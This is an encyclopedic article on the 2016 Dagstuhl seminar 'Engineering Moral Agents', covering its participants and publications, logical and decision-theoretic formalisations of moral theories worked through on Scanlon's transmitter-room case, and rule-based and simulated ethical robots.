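# Dagstuhl Seminar 16222, "Engineering Moral Agents" (2016)

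## The 2016 seminar: who met, what they asked and what they published

Dagstuhl Seminar 16222, "Engineering Moral Agents – from Human Morality to Artificial Morality", was a research meeting on how to make machines follow moral norms. Twenty-six researchers, mainly philosophers, logicians, computer scientists and roboticists, met from 29 May to 3 June 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre for computer science in south-west Germany.

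Schloss Dagstuhl holds meetings of this kind all year round, and more than 3,500 computer scientists attend its events each year, according to its press release for the seminar, *Können Computer moralische Prinzipien berücksichtigen?* ("Can computers take moral principles into account?", 2016). In *Engineering Moral Agents*, a blog post from the last day of the week, Winfield (2016) called a Dagstuhl "a kind of science retreat", at which people from several disciplines work intensively on one problem. Afterwards a Dagstuhl Report appears in a periodical with twelve issues a year. Under the rules in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Reports Overview*, the organisers edit the report on their own seminar and the speakers get credit for the abstracts of their talks, so the report is closer to minutes than to an outside assessment.

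The week-long seminar was about machine ethics, the study of how to design artificial agents that follow moral, legal and social norms. The organisers used "machine ethics" and "artificial morality" interchangeably, but Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, uses "artificial morality" for the branch of AI that tries to give machines moral capacities and "machine ethics" for the philosophical study of the questions that work raises.

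Machine ethics was then about a decade old as an organised field. In *The status of machine ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) reported on a 2005 symposium where computer scientists and philosophers had tried to clarify what the new field was. In 2016 the Dagstuhl organisers still described most of the work as "exploratory and speculative" and thought that nobody had yet identified the hard research questions. The field did not grow quickly afterwards. Winfield (2025) called it basic research by a very small community and knew of no ethical robots in real-world use.

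Two families of moral theory come up throughout the seminar's papers. In consequentialist theories, whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Under utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, the right act is the one that brings about the greatest total welfare. In deontological theories, duties or rules require some acts and forbid others, even when breaking a rule would have better results. The usual illustration is the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem, from 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. A utilitarian compares five deaths with one and throws the switch. A deontologist first asks whether doing so breaks a duty, such as the duty not to kill, and deontologists disagree about the answer.

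Schloss Dagstuhl offered the press more practical cases. A driverless car detects a child running into the road, but swerving risks a head-on collision with another vehicle. A drone has found its assigned target, but striking it may also hit bystanders. A care robot in someone's home has to react fast in a medical emergency.

### The organisers and their guests

Four people organised the seminar. Michael Fisher was professor of computer science at the University of Liverpool and directed a British network on the verification and validation of autonomous systems, that is, on checking that such systems meet their stated requirements and do what people want of them. Christian List was professor of political science and philosophy at the London School of Economics. Marija Slavkovik was a postdoctoral research fellow in information and media studies at the University of Bergen. Alan Winfield,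 professor of electronic engineering at the University of the West of England in Bristol, also ran that university's science communication unit. (The press release leaves Slavkovik out; the seminar's own page and all its publications include her.)

Their guests included three pioneers of machine ethics. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, had published an influential paper in 2006 that sorted machines into four categories of moral agency, from none to full. Kitchen knives and hammers belong in the lowest category because people decide how to use them, such as whether to use a knife for surgery or for stabbing. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, had written the report on the 2005 symposium.

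The logicians included John Horty of Maryland, Marek Sergot of Imperial College London, Jan Broersen of Utrecht, Albert Anglberger of Munich and Joseph Halpern of Cornell, who worked on how agents with limited time and information should make decisions. The philosophers included Johannes Himmelreich, Andreas Matthias, Janina Sombetzki and Kevin Baum. Kai Spiekermann, from List's institution, represented political philosophy, and Marcus Pivato of Cergy-Pontoise represented economic theory. The roboticists were Winfield and Vincent Berenz, who was at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Louise Dennis of Liverpool and Holger Hermanns of Saarland University shared Fisher's interest in verification, and Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville worked on the safety and misuse of AI.

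All twenty-six participants worked at universities except Berenz, who worked at a research institute. None came from a company building driverless cars or care robots. The absence of such companies was a limitation for a meeting about engineering. It was also awkward, because the organisers ended the week by warning against leaving the design of moral machines to individual companies.

### Aims and timetable

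*Engineering moral agents* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2016), the slides that opened the week, argued that ethical, legal and social problems typically hold back the adoption of autonomous systems, and that engineering problems rarely do. Moral philosophy offered a vast body of work, but its lessons might not carry over to machines, because philosophers had developed it for agents who are mortal and emotional, who depend on society and whose peers train and motivate them.

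The organisers also saw an advantage in machines. People can only infer another person's intentions from words and deeds, or trust that person's account of them. Engineers can read a robot's program, in some cases expose the deliberation behind an act, and build in the conduct they want. Moral norms might then bind machines more tightly than they bind people. This argument is good for a machine whose moral rules someone has written down, but much weaker for one that has learned its behaviour from examples, because it is often unclear why such a system learned the solution it did. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) later conceded this point in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by nine of the participants.

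Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering Moral Agents*, the seminar's web page, carries the published motivation. The participants were to work towards identifying the central questions about:

1. what moral agency is, in humans and in other systems, and how to put the concept to practical use;
2. how to formalise ethical theories and turn them into algorithms;
3. whether formal methods can verify a machine's ethics;
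4. which regulatory structures should govern the role of artificial agents in society.

The first half of the week was devoted to teaching. The organisers thought philosophers had to teach engineers the range of options in moral philosophy, and engineers had to teach philosophers about autonomy, verification and automated reasoning. The Schloss Dagstuhl timetable therefore includes nine hour-long tutorials. Moor, Susan Leigh Anderson and Himmelreich gave theirs on Monday; Dennis, Pivato, Horty, Broersen and Halpern on Tuesday; and Matthias on Wednesday morning. Fifteen others introduced themselves in 15-minute slots, and Yampolskiy and Sergot gave half-hour talks, so everyone on the participant list spoke.

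One tutorial abstract concerns people and machines acting together rather than a lone robot facing a dilemma. *Dagstuhl Seminar 16222*, the record of Matthias's talk kept by his university, Lingnan in Hong Kong, describes them as forming "hybrid agents" that act within the moral and legal frameworks of human societies and raise moral problems of their own. On this view, a moral machine is only a means to better interaction with humans, for the humans' benefit.

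The main discussion began on Thursday, with about four and a half hours of parallel group work and an hour-long panel, and the groups finished on Friday morning. The organisers had proposed four topics: which AI systems machine ethics should cover, how to formalise ethics and moral agency, how to implement machine ethics, and how to validate, certify or verify the resulting behaviour. For the first topic, the timetable gives the examples of a driverless car, which clearly raises ethical concerns, and a web browser, which is a doubtful case.

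According to the opening slides, the topics might "evolve/split/merge", and they did merge. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, reports that the participants split into two groups, one on formalising moral reasoning and the other on implementing it. The implementation group also covered verification, transparency and accountability. Neither the web browser nor regulation had its own group, although regulation had been one of the four published aims. The organisers described formalisation as a challenge for philosophical research and implementation as one for computer science and robotics, so the two groups reflected the divide between disciplines that the organisers had set out to bridge.

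### Ethics for computer scientists

Kevin Baum's talk addressed the divide between computer science and philosophy. Baum had degrees in both subjects and had taught ethics to computer science students at Saarland University since 2015, in part with Hermanns. *Engineering Moral Agents*, the slides for the talk, outlines their lecture course, "Ethics for Nerds". The course starts with the main moral theories and basic concepts such as right, wrong and permissible. Students then consider the personal responsibilities of computer scientists and whether the profession needs a code of ethics. They apply these ideas to surveillance, hacking and fitness trackers, then move on to autonomous weapons, driverless cars and machine ethics. The computer scientists at Dagstuhl were very interested in the material. The organisers added that a database of moral dilemmas from the literature would help the two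 disciplines work together, because researchers could use it as a benchmark when they formalise or implement moral reasoning.

Baum also argued that what an autonomous car ought to do in a given situation is a different question from which moral theory to install in it, and that a consequentialist could have good reason not to build consequentialist cars. Suppose consequentialism is true, and a car can avoid killing two people who have run into the road without looking only by driving into a wall and killing its owner. A consequentialist car would drive into the wall. But nobody would buy such a car, so few would be on the road, and by consequentialist standards that might be worse than having many cars that follow deontological rules. It might even be worse than having many cars that do not deliberate at all, an option Sjur Dyrkolbotn of Utrecht had argued for.

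The argument appeals to engineers because they can rule out some theories for a particular machine without first settling which theory is correct, a task for which Spiekermann had asked for "another 2000 years". Its weak point is the premise about buyers, though that has some support. Charisi and colleagues cite work from 2016 on driverless cars as showing that the theory easiest to implement, in this case utilitarianism, may not be the one that society trusts most. The premise also depends on buyers having a choice. If a law fixed the same settings for every new car, buyers could no longer choose a more protective model, though they could keep driving their old one.

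### Three publications

The seminar's formal record is *Engineering Moral Agents* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2016), published in *Dagstuhl Reports*, volume 6, issue 5, pages 114 to 137. According to its executive summary, the report contains highlights of the two discussions, abstracts of the tutorials and of some of the self-introductions, and the organisers' conclusions. The summary describes two main approaches to building a moral machine, explicit constraints and training, and mentions hybrids of the two. It also reports that the philosophers and other non-computer scientists became more receptive to formalisation, since stating a moral theory precisely enough for a machine is a way to test how robust the theory is.

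The four organisers wrote "Engineering Moral Machines" for a wider readership and published it in the German computing journal *Informatik-Spektrum* in 2016. The short article compares the constraint-based and training approaches, then covers each of the two discussion groups. The part on formalisation covers logic, decision theory and a framework by List and the economist Franz Dietrich. The part on implementation ranges from safety standards to how moral machines may affect the societies that use them. It ends with a doubt Spiekermann raised in the closing discussion about whether a machine needs a complete moral code.

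The position paper by Charisi and colleagues is longer and more argumentative. Its nine authors, all participants, were Vicky Charisi, Dennis, Fisher, Robert Lieck, Matthias, Slavkovik, Sombetzki, Winfield and Yampolskiy. They set aside the question of which moral theory a machine should follow, which had received most of the attention, and asked how to make sure that a machine does what society has decided it should do. They reasoned that people can behave ethically because they choose to, whereas a machine's motive always comes from its designers, its users and the regulators, who all need to be convinced that the machine behaves as they intended. The paper therefore has long middle sections on implementation, verification and transparency, and a last one on machines that people build or manipulate to do wrong.

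The paper also addresses the seminar's first aim, on moral agency, more fully than the other publications do. It proposes treating a machine's capacity for moral agency as a sliding scale and calls for philosophers to work out how each moral theory changes when an agent lower on that scale replaces a human. It illustrates why this matters with Stuart Armstrong's Cake or Death case, in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. No moral philosopher would regard that as a dilemma, but a machine has no common sense unless someone programs it in, so engineers need to know which elementary moral judgements they must include.

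### The organisers' verdict and the later seminars

The organisers thought, "perhaps immodest[ly]", that the week had advanced the field and opened new channels of communication, and in the report's abstract they claimed to have laid the foundations for a long-term endeavour. Winfield left with the sense of having moved "a little closer to engineering artificial morality". All these assessments come from participants, but they are modest, and the joint papers do show philosophers and engineers working together after the seminar.

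The only failure the organisers plainly admitted was in the guest list. On Schloss Dagstuhl's page, they wrote that the machine-learning community was "severely under-represented" and that future discussions should make more effort to include it. This was a serious gap, because training was one of the two approaches the seminar had set out to compare, and the people who knew most about it were largely missing. Charisi and colleagues themselves observed that the most recent major breakthroughs in AI had come from statistical methods. Explicit rules had expert advocates at Dagstuhl in Horty, Sergot, Dennis and Fisher, while learning had far fewer, including Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson.

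A second seminar, which the organisers had hoped to hold in 2018, took place from 22 to 26 April 2019. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Ethics and Trust* lists thirty-five participants, twelve of whom had attended in 2016. Astrid Weiss of TU Wien replaced Winfield as an organiser. The organisers widened the subject to trust and human-robot interaction, and returned to practical implementation and to verification and validation, which they felt the first meeting had left open. Their list of the participants' backgrounds again omits machine learning. In one tutorial, the roboticist Raja Chatila rejected the premise of the whole enterprise. His abstract, printed in *Ethics and Trust* by Fisher, List and colleagues, denies that computational systems can make ethical decisions, arguing that ethical discernment is more than computation.

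Schloss Dagstuhl lists one further related seminar, held in September 2023 with Fisher and Slavkovik among its organisers. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, still includes ethically sensitive robots as a goal, but much of it concerns the duties of the businesses, universities and governments around them. This time industry representatives took part in the seminar. The participants drafted a joint document on those duties, published in December 2025 as *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*.

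## Putting moral theories into a form a machine can use

In 1998 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon published a case in which Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room. Equipment has fallen on his arm and crushed his hand, and it keeps giving him agonising electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, but it is broadcasting a World Cup match that will not finish for an hour. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon asked whether they should rescue Jones now or after the match, and whether the answer depends on how many people are watching.

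Fisher and colleagues used the Jones case to introduce the formalisation discussion group's work. A machine that follows explicit constraints usually needs them stated in logic or mathematics. The organisers' article does not work the case out in logic, decision theory or Dietrich and List's framework, but the case is simple enough to try in all three, and the results differ.

### Rules with exceptions

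Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(A) means that A ought to be the case. An act is permissible if there is no obligation to refrain from it. A programmer can use this logic to derive further duties from a stated set and check that the set is consistent. But in standard deontic logic O(rescue) and O(not rescue) contradict each other, and the transmitter room case seems to provide grounds for both. The standard system has no way to let one duty override the other.

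Default logic does. It goes back to the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, according to Thomason (2012), in *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of the book of the same name in which Horty turned it into a theory of reasons. A default is a rule that holds unless a stronger one defeats it. The stock example, which also appears in the slides by Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, is a bird named Tweety. Birds fly, so Tweety flies. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, the stronger default that penguins do not fly defeats that conclusion. The Jones case can take the same form. Let M mean that a match is on air, P that someone is in severe pain, and R that the rescue happens now:

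- Broadcast rule: M → ¬R (if a match is on air, do not interrupt it for a rescue).
- Rescue rule: P → R (if someone is in severe pain, rescue them now).
- Priority: broadcast rule < rescue rule.

Horty's logic picks out the set of defaults that an ideal reasoner would settle on. The set must contain all and only the defaults that pass three tests: the default's premise is true, the set's conclusions do not contradict it, and no stronger default with a true premise supports the opposite. The two rules here give four candidate sets. The empty set fails because it omits the rescue rule, which passes the tests. The set with only the broadcast rule fails because the rescue rule defeats the broadcast rule, and the set with both fails because the rules contradict each other. The remaining set contains only the rescue rule, so the rescuers should free Jones now. In Horty's terms, their reason is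 that rule's premise, that Jones is in severe pain.

Without the priority, the broadcast rule alone and the rescue rule alone would each be an acceptable set. Horty describes three responses to such a tie. The reasoner can pick one set arbitrarily. It can accept the obligations from both, in which case the rescuers ought to free Jones now and also ought not to. Or it can accept only what every set supports, which here is nothing.

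The size of the audience appears in neither rule, so a billion viewers would not change the verdict. Horty's extended logic also lets a machine reason about the priorities themselves, so anyone who thinks that numbers matter can reverse the order above some audience size. Anyone who thinks that entertainment should not count against agony at all can add a rule that excludes the broadcast rule from consideration. Horty calls this exclusion and illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school, and has promised to consider only the boy's interests. The harm to public education would normally be a reason against the school, but the promise excludes it.

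Sergot presented related tools, including "see to it that" logic, which he uses to represent normative relations between agents. This logic can distinguish between the transmitter going off and a particular engineer seeing to it that it does, which matters when several people could help Jones and somebody has to be responsible. His talk also covered value-based argumentation, in which the ranking of the values behind two arguments helps settle which one prevails, and "prioritised defeasible conditional imperatives". These are commands of the form "if this, do that", with ranks and exceptions, much like the two rules for Jones.

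Fisher and colleagues saw it as an advantage that many of these logics can represent competing moral theories, including deontological ones, without determining the verdict. But somebody has to supply the rules and their order. Thomason doubted that anyone had even the beginnings of a theory of how a rational agent would acquire its defaults. It is also unclear whether a wrong answer from a default is evidence against the default or just an exception to it. Horty is now working on part of the problem for norms that exist in writing. He co-leads AXAIS, a project that aims to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic codes, automatically into a form that AI systems can use. Its funder, WWTF in Vienna, still describes getting norms into such a form as a central open problem.

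### Adding up welfare

Pivato gave an overview of formalisations from decision theory. They assign a utility or welfare function to everyone a decision might affect and treat moral reasoning as an optimisation problem. A utilitarian machine would add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome, weight each total by the probability of that outcome, and choose the action with the highest expected total.

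Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones loses 10,000 units of welfare if the rescuers wait. There is a one in four chance of a goal during the fifteen-minute interruption, and each viewer loses 0.04 units if they miss one and nothing otherwise, so each viewer's expected loss is 0.01 units. With 200,000 viewers, the audience's expected loss is 2,000 units, which is less than Jones would lose by waiting, so the rescuers should act. They should wait if there are 5 million viewers, because the expected loss is then 50,000 units. The audience's expected loss equals Jones's loss at one million viewers.

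As long as each viewer loses something, changing the numbers only changes how large the audience must be for the total to favour leaving Jones where he is. Scanlon presented the case as an objection to adding up harms in this way. The adding causes the problem, and a machine could optimise without it. A machine that maximised the welfare of the worst-off person would free Jones however many people were watching, and it would still be judging acts by their consequences.

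Decision theory handles uncertainty naturally and gives an answer wherever someone can supply the numbers, but supplying them is hard. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) object to machines that learn morality from a numerical reward, because this assumes that an act's moral quality can be measured. The designer also has to decide whose welfare to count. The Dagstuhl group was content to include humans and other sentient animals, and perhaps the environment, but noted that conscious AI, if it ever existed, might require reconsidering this.

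### One ranking for every theory?

Philosophers have also asked whether moral theories that are not about outcomes could be written in the same mathematical form. Consequentialising a theory means rewriting it as a single ranking of options from better to worse, so that the permissible options in any situation are the highest-ranked ones available. If this worked for every theory, engineers would need only one kind of moral program, an optimiser, and could load different rankings into it. Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that it works for every plausible theory, but Campbell Brown has argued that it does not.

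Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, side with Brown. They presented an earlier version of the paper at Dagstuhl before it appeared in the *Philosophical Review*. One of their examples, from the economist Amartya Sen, is a polite dinner guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. If there is a small slice and a medium one, the guest must take the small one. If there is also a large slice, the guest may take either the small or the medium one. No single ranking of the slices gives both results, because the first requires small to rank above medium, while the second requires medium to rank at least as high as small, since otherwise it would not be among the best slices on offer.

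A consequentialiser can describe the options more finely. "A medium slice, leaving a large one" and "a medium slice, the largest there" are then different options and can be ranked differently. Dietrich and List show that this move always succeeds. If the description of each option includes the entire situation, no option occurs twice, and one can place the permissible options above the impermissible ones. But such a ranking only repeats the theory's verdicts, so it doesn't help a machine choose in a situation its programmer has not already judged. The group also concluded that one can consequentialise any theory by counting enough of the context as part of the consequence, but that the result is of little use for programming.

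Dreier and Portmore use the word less broadly. They let the ranking depend on who is acting, which deals with some famous cases. In one from Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine if a passer-by, Jim, kills the tenth. A theory that strictly bans killing can have Jim rank killing one person himself as worse than the captain killing ten. This does not help with the cake, because what is polite depends on the other slices, not on who the guest is.

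### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List's own proposal starts from a rightness function. In a context K, an agent has a set of available options, [K]. The rightness function R returns R(K), the subset of those options that are permissible. With three slices on the plate, it returns small and medium, and with two, it returns small. If it returns no options, the agent faces a moral dilemma.

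A rightness function records verdicts without explaining them. Dietrich and List derive the verdicts from two parameters:

1. which properties of the options matter in each context, written N(K);
2. how they matter, given by a relation ⊵ that ranks sets of properties.

An option is permissible if its relevant properties rank at least as high as those of every available alternative:

R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x,K) ⊵ N(y,K) for every y in [K]}

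Here N(x,K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K. The cake example needs only one property, politeness. A slice is polite if there is a larger one on the plate, and having this property ranks above lacking it. The medium slice is polite when there are three slices and impolite when there are two, so the verdict on it changes while the ranking of properties stays the same.

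Dietrich and List have a more serious example than table manners. It is inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin. An agent can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose the total welfare of these options is 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. Many people would save the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but would save the one from death rather than the billions from a very slight impairment. These preferences are circular, so no ranking of the three options from best to worst fits them.

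Dietrich and List break the circle by adding a property, disrespect. An option is disrespectful if some alternative would spare one person a loss far greater than any loss it would impose on anyone else. Saving the billions is disrespectful when the agent could have saved a life instead. All three preferences follow from one consistent ranking of properties if every set that includes disrespect ranks below every set that does not, and total welfare decides all other comparisons.

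Leaving Jones under the equipment is disrespectful by the same definition, since he would suffer an hour of agony and no viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of football. So the rescuers should free him even when 5 million small losses add up to more than his. Under this account, unlike the broadcast and rescue rules, the choice still depends on total losses when no single person's loss stands out.

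Dietrich and List also use the two parameters to classify theories. They call a theory consequentialist if the properties that matter never depend on the context, and universalist if the same properties matter in every context. They prove that any theory in their framework that is not universalist has a universalist counterpart with the same verdicts. A programmer can therefore use one fixed list of moral considerations, but the list may have to include properties that depend on the context, as politeness does.

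Dietrich and List acknowledge that the complaint against consequentialising also applies to their framework. If "being this option in this context" counts as a property, the framework can represent any set of verdicts, which makes the representation empty. They avoid this by admitting only properties that meet some standard, such as being natural, simple or salient to humans. This is sensible, but the standard comes from human judgement rather than the mathematics.

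The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, makes a related objection to their wider work on choice. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, a model on which only the colour of the cup matters predicts the same choice, and Dietrich and List do not explain why that model is wrong. Schwarz also thinks their account captures only one kind of reason. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but the walker ultimately cares about staying dry, and only dryness would appear among the properties that matter. Horty's defaults can start from facts like the rain. A robot needs both kinds of reason, because its sensors detect facts such as rain or pain, but it also needs a representation of what ultimately matters.

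### Right acts or right reasons

Two theories can agree about every act and still disagree about why the acts are right. The group left open whether a moral machine needs to get only the acts right or the reasons as well.

The reasons a machine acts on matter even to someone who cares only about its behaviour, because they determine what it does in cases that nobody has tested. A machine that adds up welfare and a machine that follows the rescue rule both free Jones when 200,000 people are watching, but when 5 million are watching, the welfare machine leaves him there. An engineer who had tested only small audiences would take them for the same machine. If two theories agreed in every possible case, machines built on them would behave identically and differ only in the explanations they gave, but nobody can test a machine on every possible case.

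Baum and colleagues go further and make good reasons the goal. Their example is a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It has two defaults in Horty's style, which are to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning. The rescue has priority. They require only that the robot's reasons justify what it does, and do not try to settle what is morally right when someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person. They distinguish an act supported by the agent's own reasons from one supported by the reasons that actually exist. The distinction matters here because a robot that moves onto an occupied square of the simulated bridge pushes the person there into the water. A robot that puts the rescue first could therefore do what its own reasons support and still push a second person into the water.

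### Limited information and computing power

Halpern insisted that a moral theory for machines cannot assume complete information or unlimited computing power. Psychologists and economists have studied bounded rationality, meaning sensible choice under such limits, at length, but the group found no equally developed account of "resource-bounded morality". It wondered whether rules, duties or virtues might work better than consequentialist calculation when time and information are short, although some versions of utilitarianism take these limits into account.

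The Jones case suggests that applying a rule might take less information than maximising welfare. To maximise welfare, a machine has to estimate the size of the audience, the chance of a goal and the strength of everyone's feelings about it, while Jones goes on getting shocks. To apply the rescue rule, it needs only one fact. But applying rules can take a lot of computation. Baum and colleagues' procedure checks every subset of the machine's defaults to find the acceptable ones. The number of subsets doubles with each added default, so twenty defaults have more than a million.

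### Does a machine need a complete moral code?

In the closing discussion, Spiekermann questioned an assumption behind much of this work, that machines cannot reason morally until someone has completely formalised common-sense morality. That may never happen, but people do not have a complete moral code either. They agree on clear cases, such as the importance of avoiding unnecessary suffering, and argue passionately about hard ones. They seem to be moral agents because they can reason about their choices and justify them, and perhaps because they can empathise. Spiekermann suggested that engineers should aim for those abilities instead of a complete formalisation.

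The formal work largely supports Spiekermann's view. Horty's logic works with unranked defaults, and Dietrich and List allow for sets of properties that are not comparable, so a machine can still run an incomplete moral code. The difficulty comes when the code doesn't settle what to do. An undecided person can often take time or ask someone, but a machine in charge of the transmitter has no neutral choice, because doing nothing leaves Jones where he is. In Baum and colleagues' design, if the defaults support several incompatible sets of duties, the robot picks one set at random.

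A more recent design from Baum's group fills it differently. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) separates a moral module, which uses Horty's logic to work out what is permissible, from a decision module, which pursues the machine's task within those limits. A human overseer or a committee corrects the moral module case by case, each time stating what the machine should have done and why. This is close to what Spiekermann had in mind, since the machine starts with an incomplete code and can give reasons for what it does. It also partly answers Thomason's question about where defaults come from, because the overseer or committee supplies the reason and the machine does not have to guess whether it has met an exception.

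Their example is an imaginary AI therapist, though they stress that they are not endorsing such products. The therapist starts with a rule to protect private data and a stronger rule to follow the patient's expressed wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The privacy rule covers his location, so the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects, and the therapist gains a rule to report foreseeable harm, which outranks privacy. The patient then sends the message again, but this time asks the therapist not to intervene. Nobody has ranked the new rule against the patient's wishes, so both reporting and staying silent are permissible, and the choice passes to the decision module. That module may base the choice on an estimate of how real the danger is, but also on what would serve its own task.

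Spiekermann's objection therefore defeats the demand for a complete moral code before anyone builds a moral machine. Designers must still decide in advance who or what takes over where the code gives no answer. If they don't, the hardest moral choices may fall to the part of the machine that has no moral rules. Learning from cases also has a drawback, since the imaginary therapist acquired its rule about reporting harm only after failing to report harm.

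## Building moral reasoning into machines: rules, training and mixtures

The second discussion group at Dagstuhl asked how to get a machine to act on a moral theory, leaving aside which theory to choose. In the constraint-based approach, designers write rules or principles and the machine checks its possible actions against them. In the training approach, they collect moral problems labelled with the right answers, and a learning algorithm looks for the pattern. A hybrid approach combines rules and training.

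For Fisher and colleagues, the clear advantage of explicit constraints is that engineers can, at least in principle, prove that the reasoning works as intended. Designers also have to decide what the machine should do before anyone uses it. Charisi and colleagues add that any setting designers leave to the customer has a clear function, so they can check that it does not violate a more general principle.

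The main difficulty is translating abstract moral principles into terms a robot can apply. Its sensors measure distances and speeds, so designers have to pick one reading of a word like "harm". The more expressive the formal language, the more computation the reasoning takes. Designers also end up settling old philosophical disputes ad hoc. Charisi and colleagues thought governments might take over some of this work. Germany's transport ministry had announced a basic policy for carmakers, under which a car should damage property rather than injure people and must not classify people by age or size.

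Engineers can train a machine without a finished moral theory if they have a rich enough set of moral problems with target judgements. Fisher and colleagues compared this to training a system to recognise cancer cells in medical images. The comparison understates the difficulty, because a laboratory can usually establish whether a cell was cancerous, while even moral philosophers disagree about many of the target judgements. The organisers also considered training slow, resource-intensive and error-prone, and thought that engineers might, in the extreme case, have to repeat it for every system. A machine trained this way might also be unable to explain why its choices were moral.

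The group found hybrids harder to judge. Charisi and colleagues sketch three designs. The first divides decisions by the principle at stake, using fixed rules where someone could die and learned preferences where only the owner's autonomy is in question. The second uses learned judgement by default and switches to rules in certain contexts. In the third, the machine learns to recognise the ethical implications of its actions and then applies a programmed theory to them.

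### A ranked list of principles

Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and their Liverpool colleague Matt Webster designed a constraint-based system for an unmanned aircraft. They published their main article on it in 2016, but *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, already contains the method and several worked cases.

In normal flight, the software agent that controls the aircraft uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, aviation's equivalent of a highway code. Ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no plan or has tried one that did not work. The agent then gets new options from a separate planner, which labels each option with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If plans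 tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares them at the next rank down.

In one case, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner returns three options:

| Landing site | Concerns the plan violates, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), breaking the low-flying rule (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
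| Field with people in it | Hitting people (5), breaking the low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), breaking the low-flying rule (2) |

The agent first rules out landing in the field with people because only that plan violates a concern of rank 5. The other two plans tie at rank 4, but landing near the power lines also violates a concern of rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

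Other designers have used rules as a veto. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for military machines blocks any plan it classes as unethical. Dennis and colleagues instead let their agent violate an ethical concern when every alternative is worse. This suits emergencies, since a failing aircraft would still come down somewhere if its agent vetoed every option.

The scheme is crude in other ways. It registers whether a plan violates a concern but not how badly, so a field with one person at its edge gets the same label as a crowded one. No amount of infrastructure damage can outweigh a single violation of rank 5. The ranks also apply within a particular context, such as taking off or cruising, and if two contexts overlap, the agent may be unable to compare concerns from one with concerns from the other. Much of the moral judgment is made in labelling the plans, and for these tests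 the programmers wrote the labelled plans by hand. A learned component might do the labelling, as in the third hybrid design, but then the agent's choices would be only as good as what that component had learned.

### A robot that looks ahead

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) had a robot work out the dangers for itself in a small arena. They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, and the arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The A-robot, named after Isaac Asimov, had to reach a goal on the far side of the hole. A second robot, the H-robot, stood in for a human. It could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, and drove straight towards it.

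Every half second, a program called the consequence engine simulated about thirty possible moves for the A-robot, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to both machines. The paper explains the scoring with a simpler case of four moves, on a scale from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 but the human falls into the hole and scores 10. If it drives straight on, both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into the human at low speed, which scores 4 for each of them and keeps the human out of the hole. When the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move that is least dangerous for the human, which in this case is turning right.

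When one H-robot was in danger, the A-robot intercepted it in every run. The researchers then added a second H-robot at the same distance from the hole and ran the experiment 33 times. The A-robot saved only one H-robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

The 14 failures are the most instructive result, because the robot had enough time to save one H-robot. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) used the videos to explain that the robot "dithers". It would set off towards one H-robot, detect the danger to the other, turn, and arrive too late for both. The successes owed a lot to chance, because no two runs began in exactly the same way. Sometimes the engine registered one danger slightly before the other, and the robot was already on its way.

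The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it, but almost any rule would have helped. A reader of the blog quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots facing an exact tie choose at random and then stick to the choice. The bridge robot by Baum and colleagues also chooses at random between incompatible sets of duties, but a machine that repeated the draw every half second could dither just as badly, so sticking to the choice matters as much as making it. Moral theories that permit either rescue rarely mention this, because they assume that the agent can finish what it starts.

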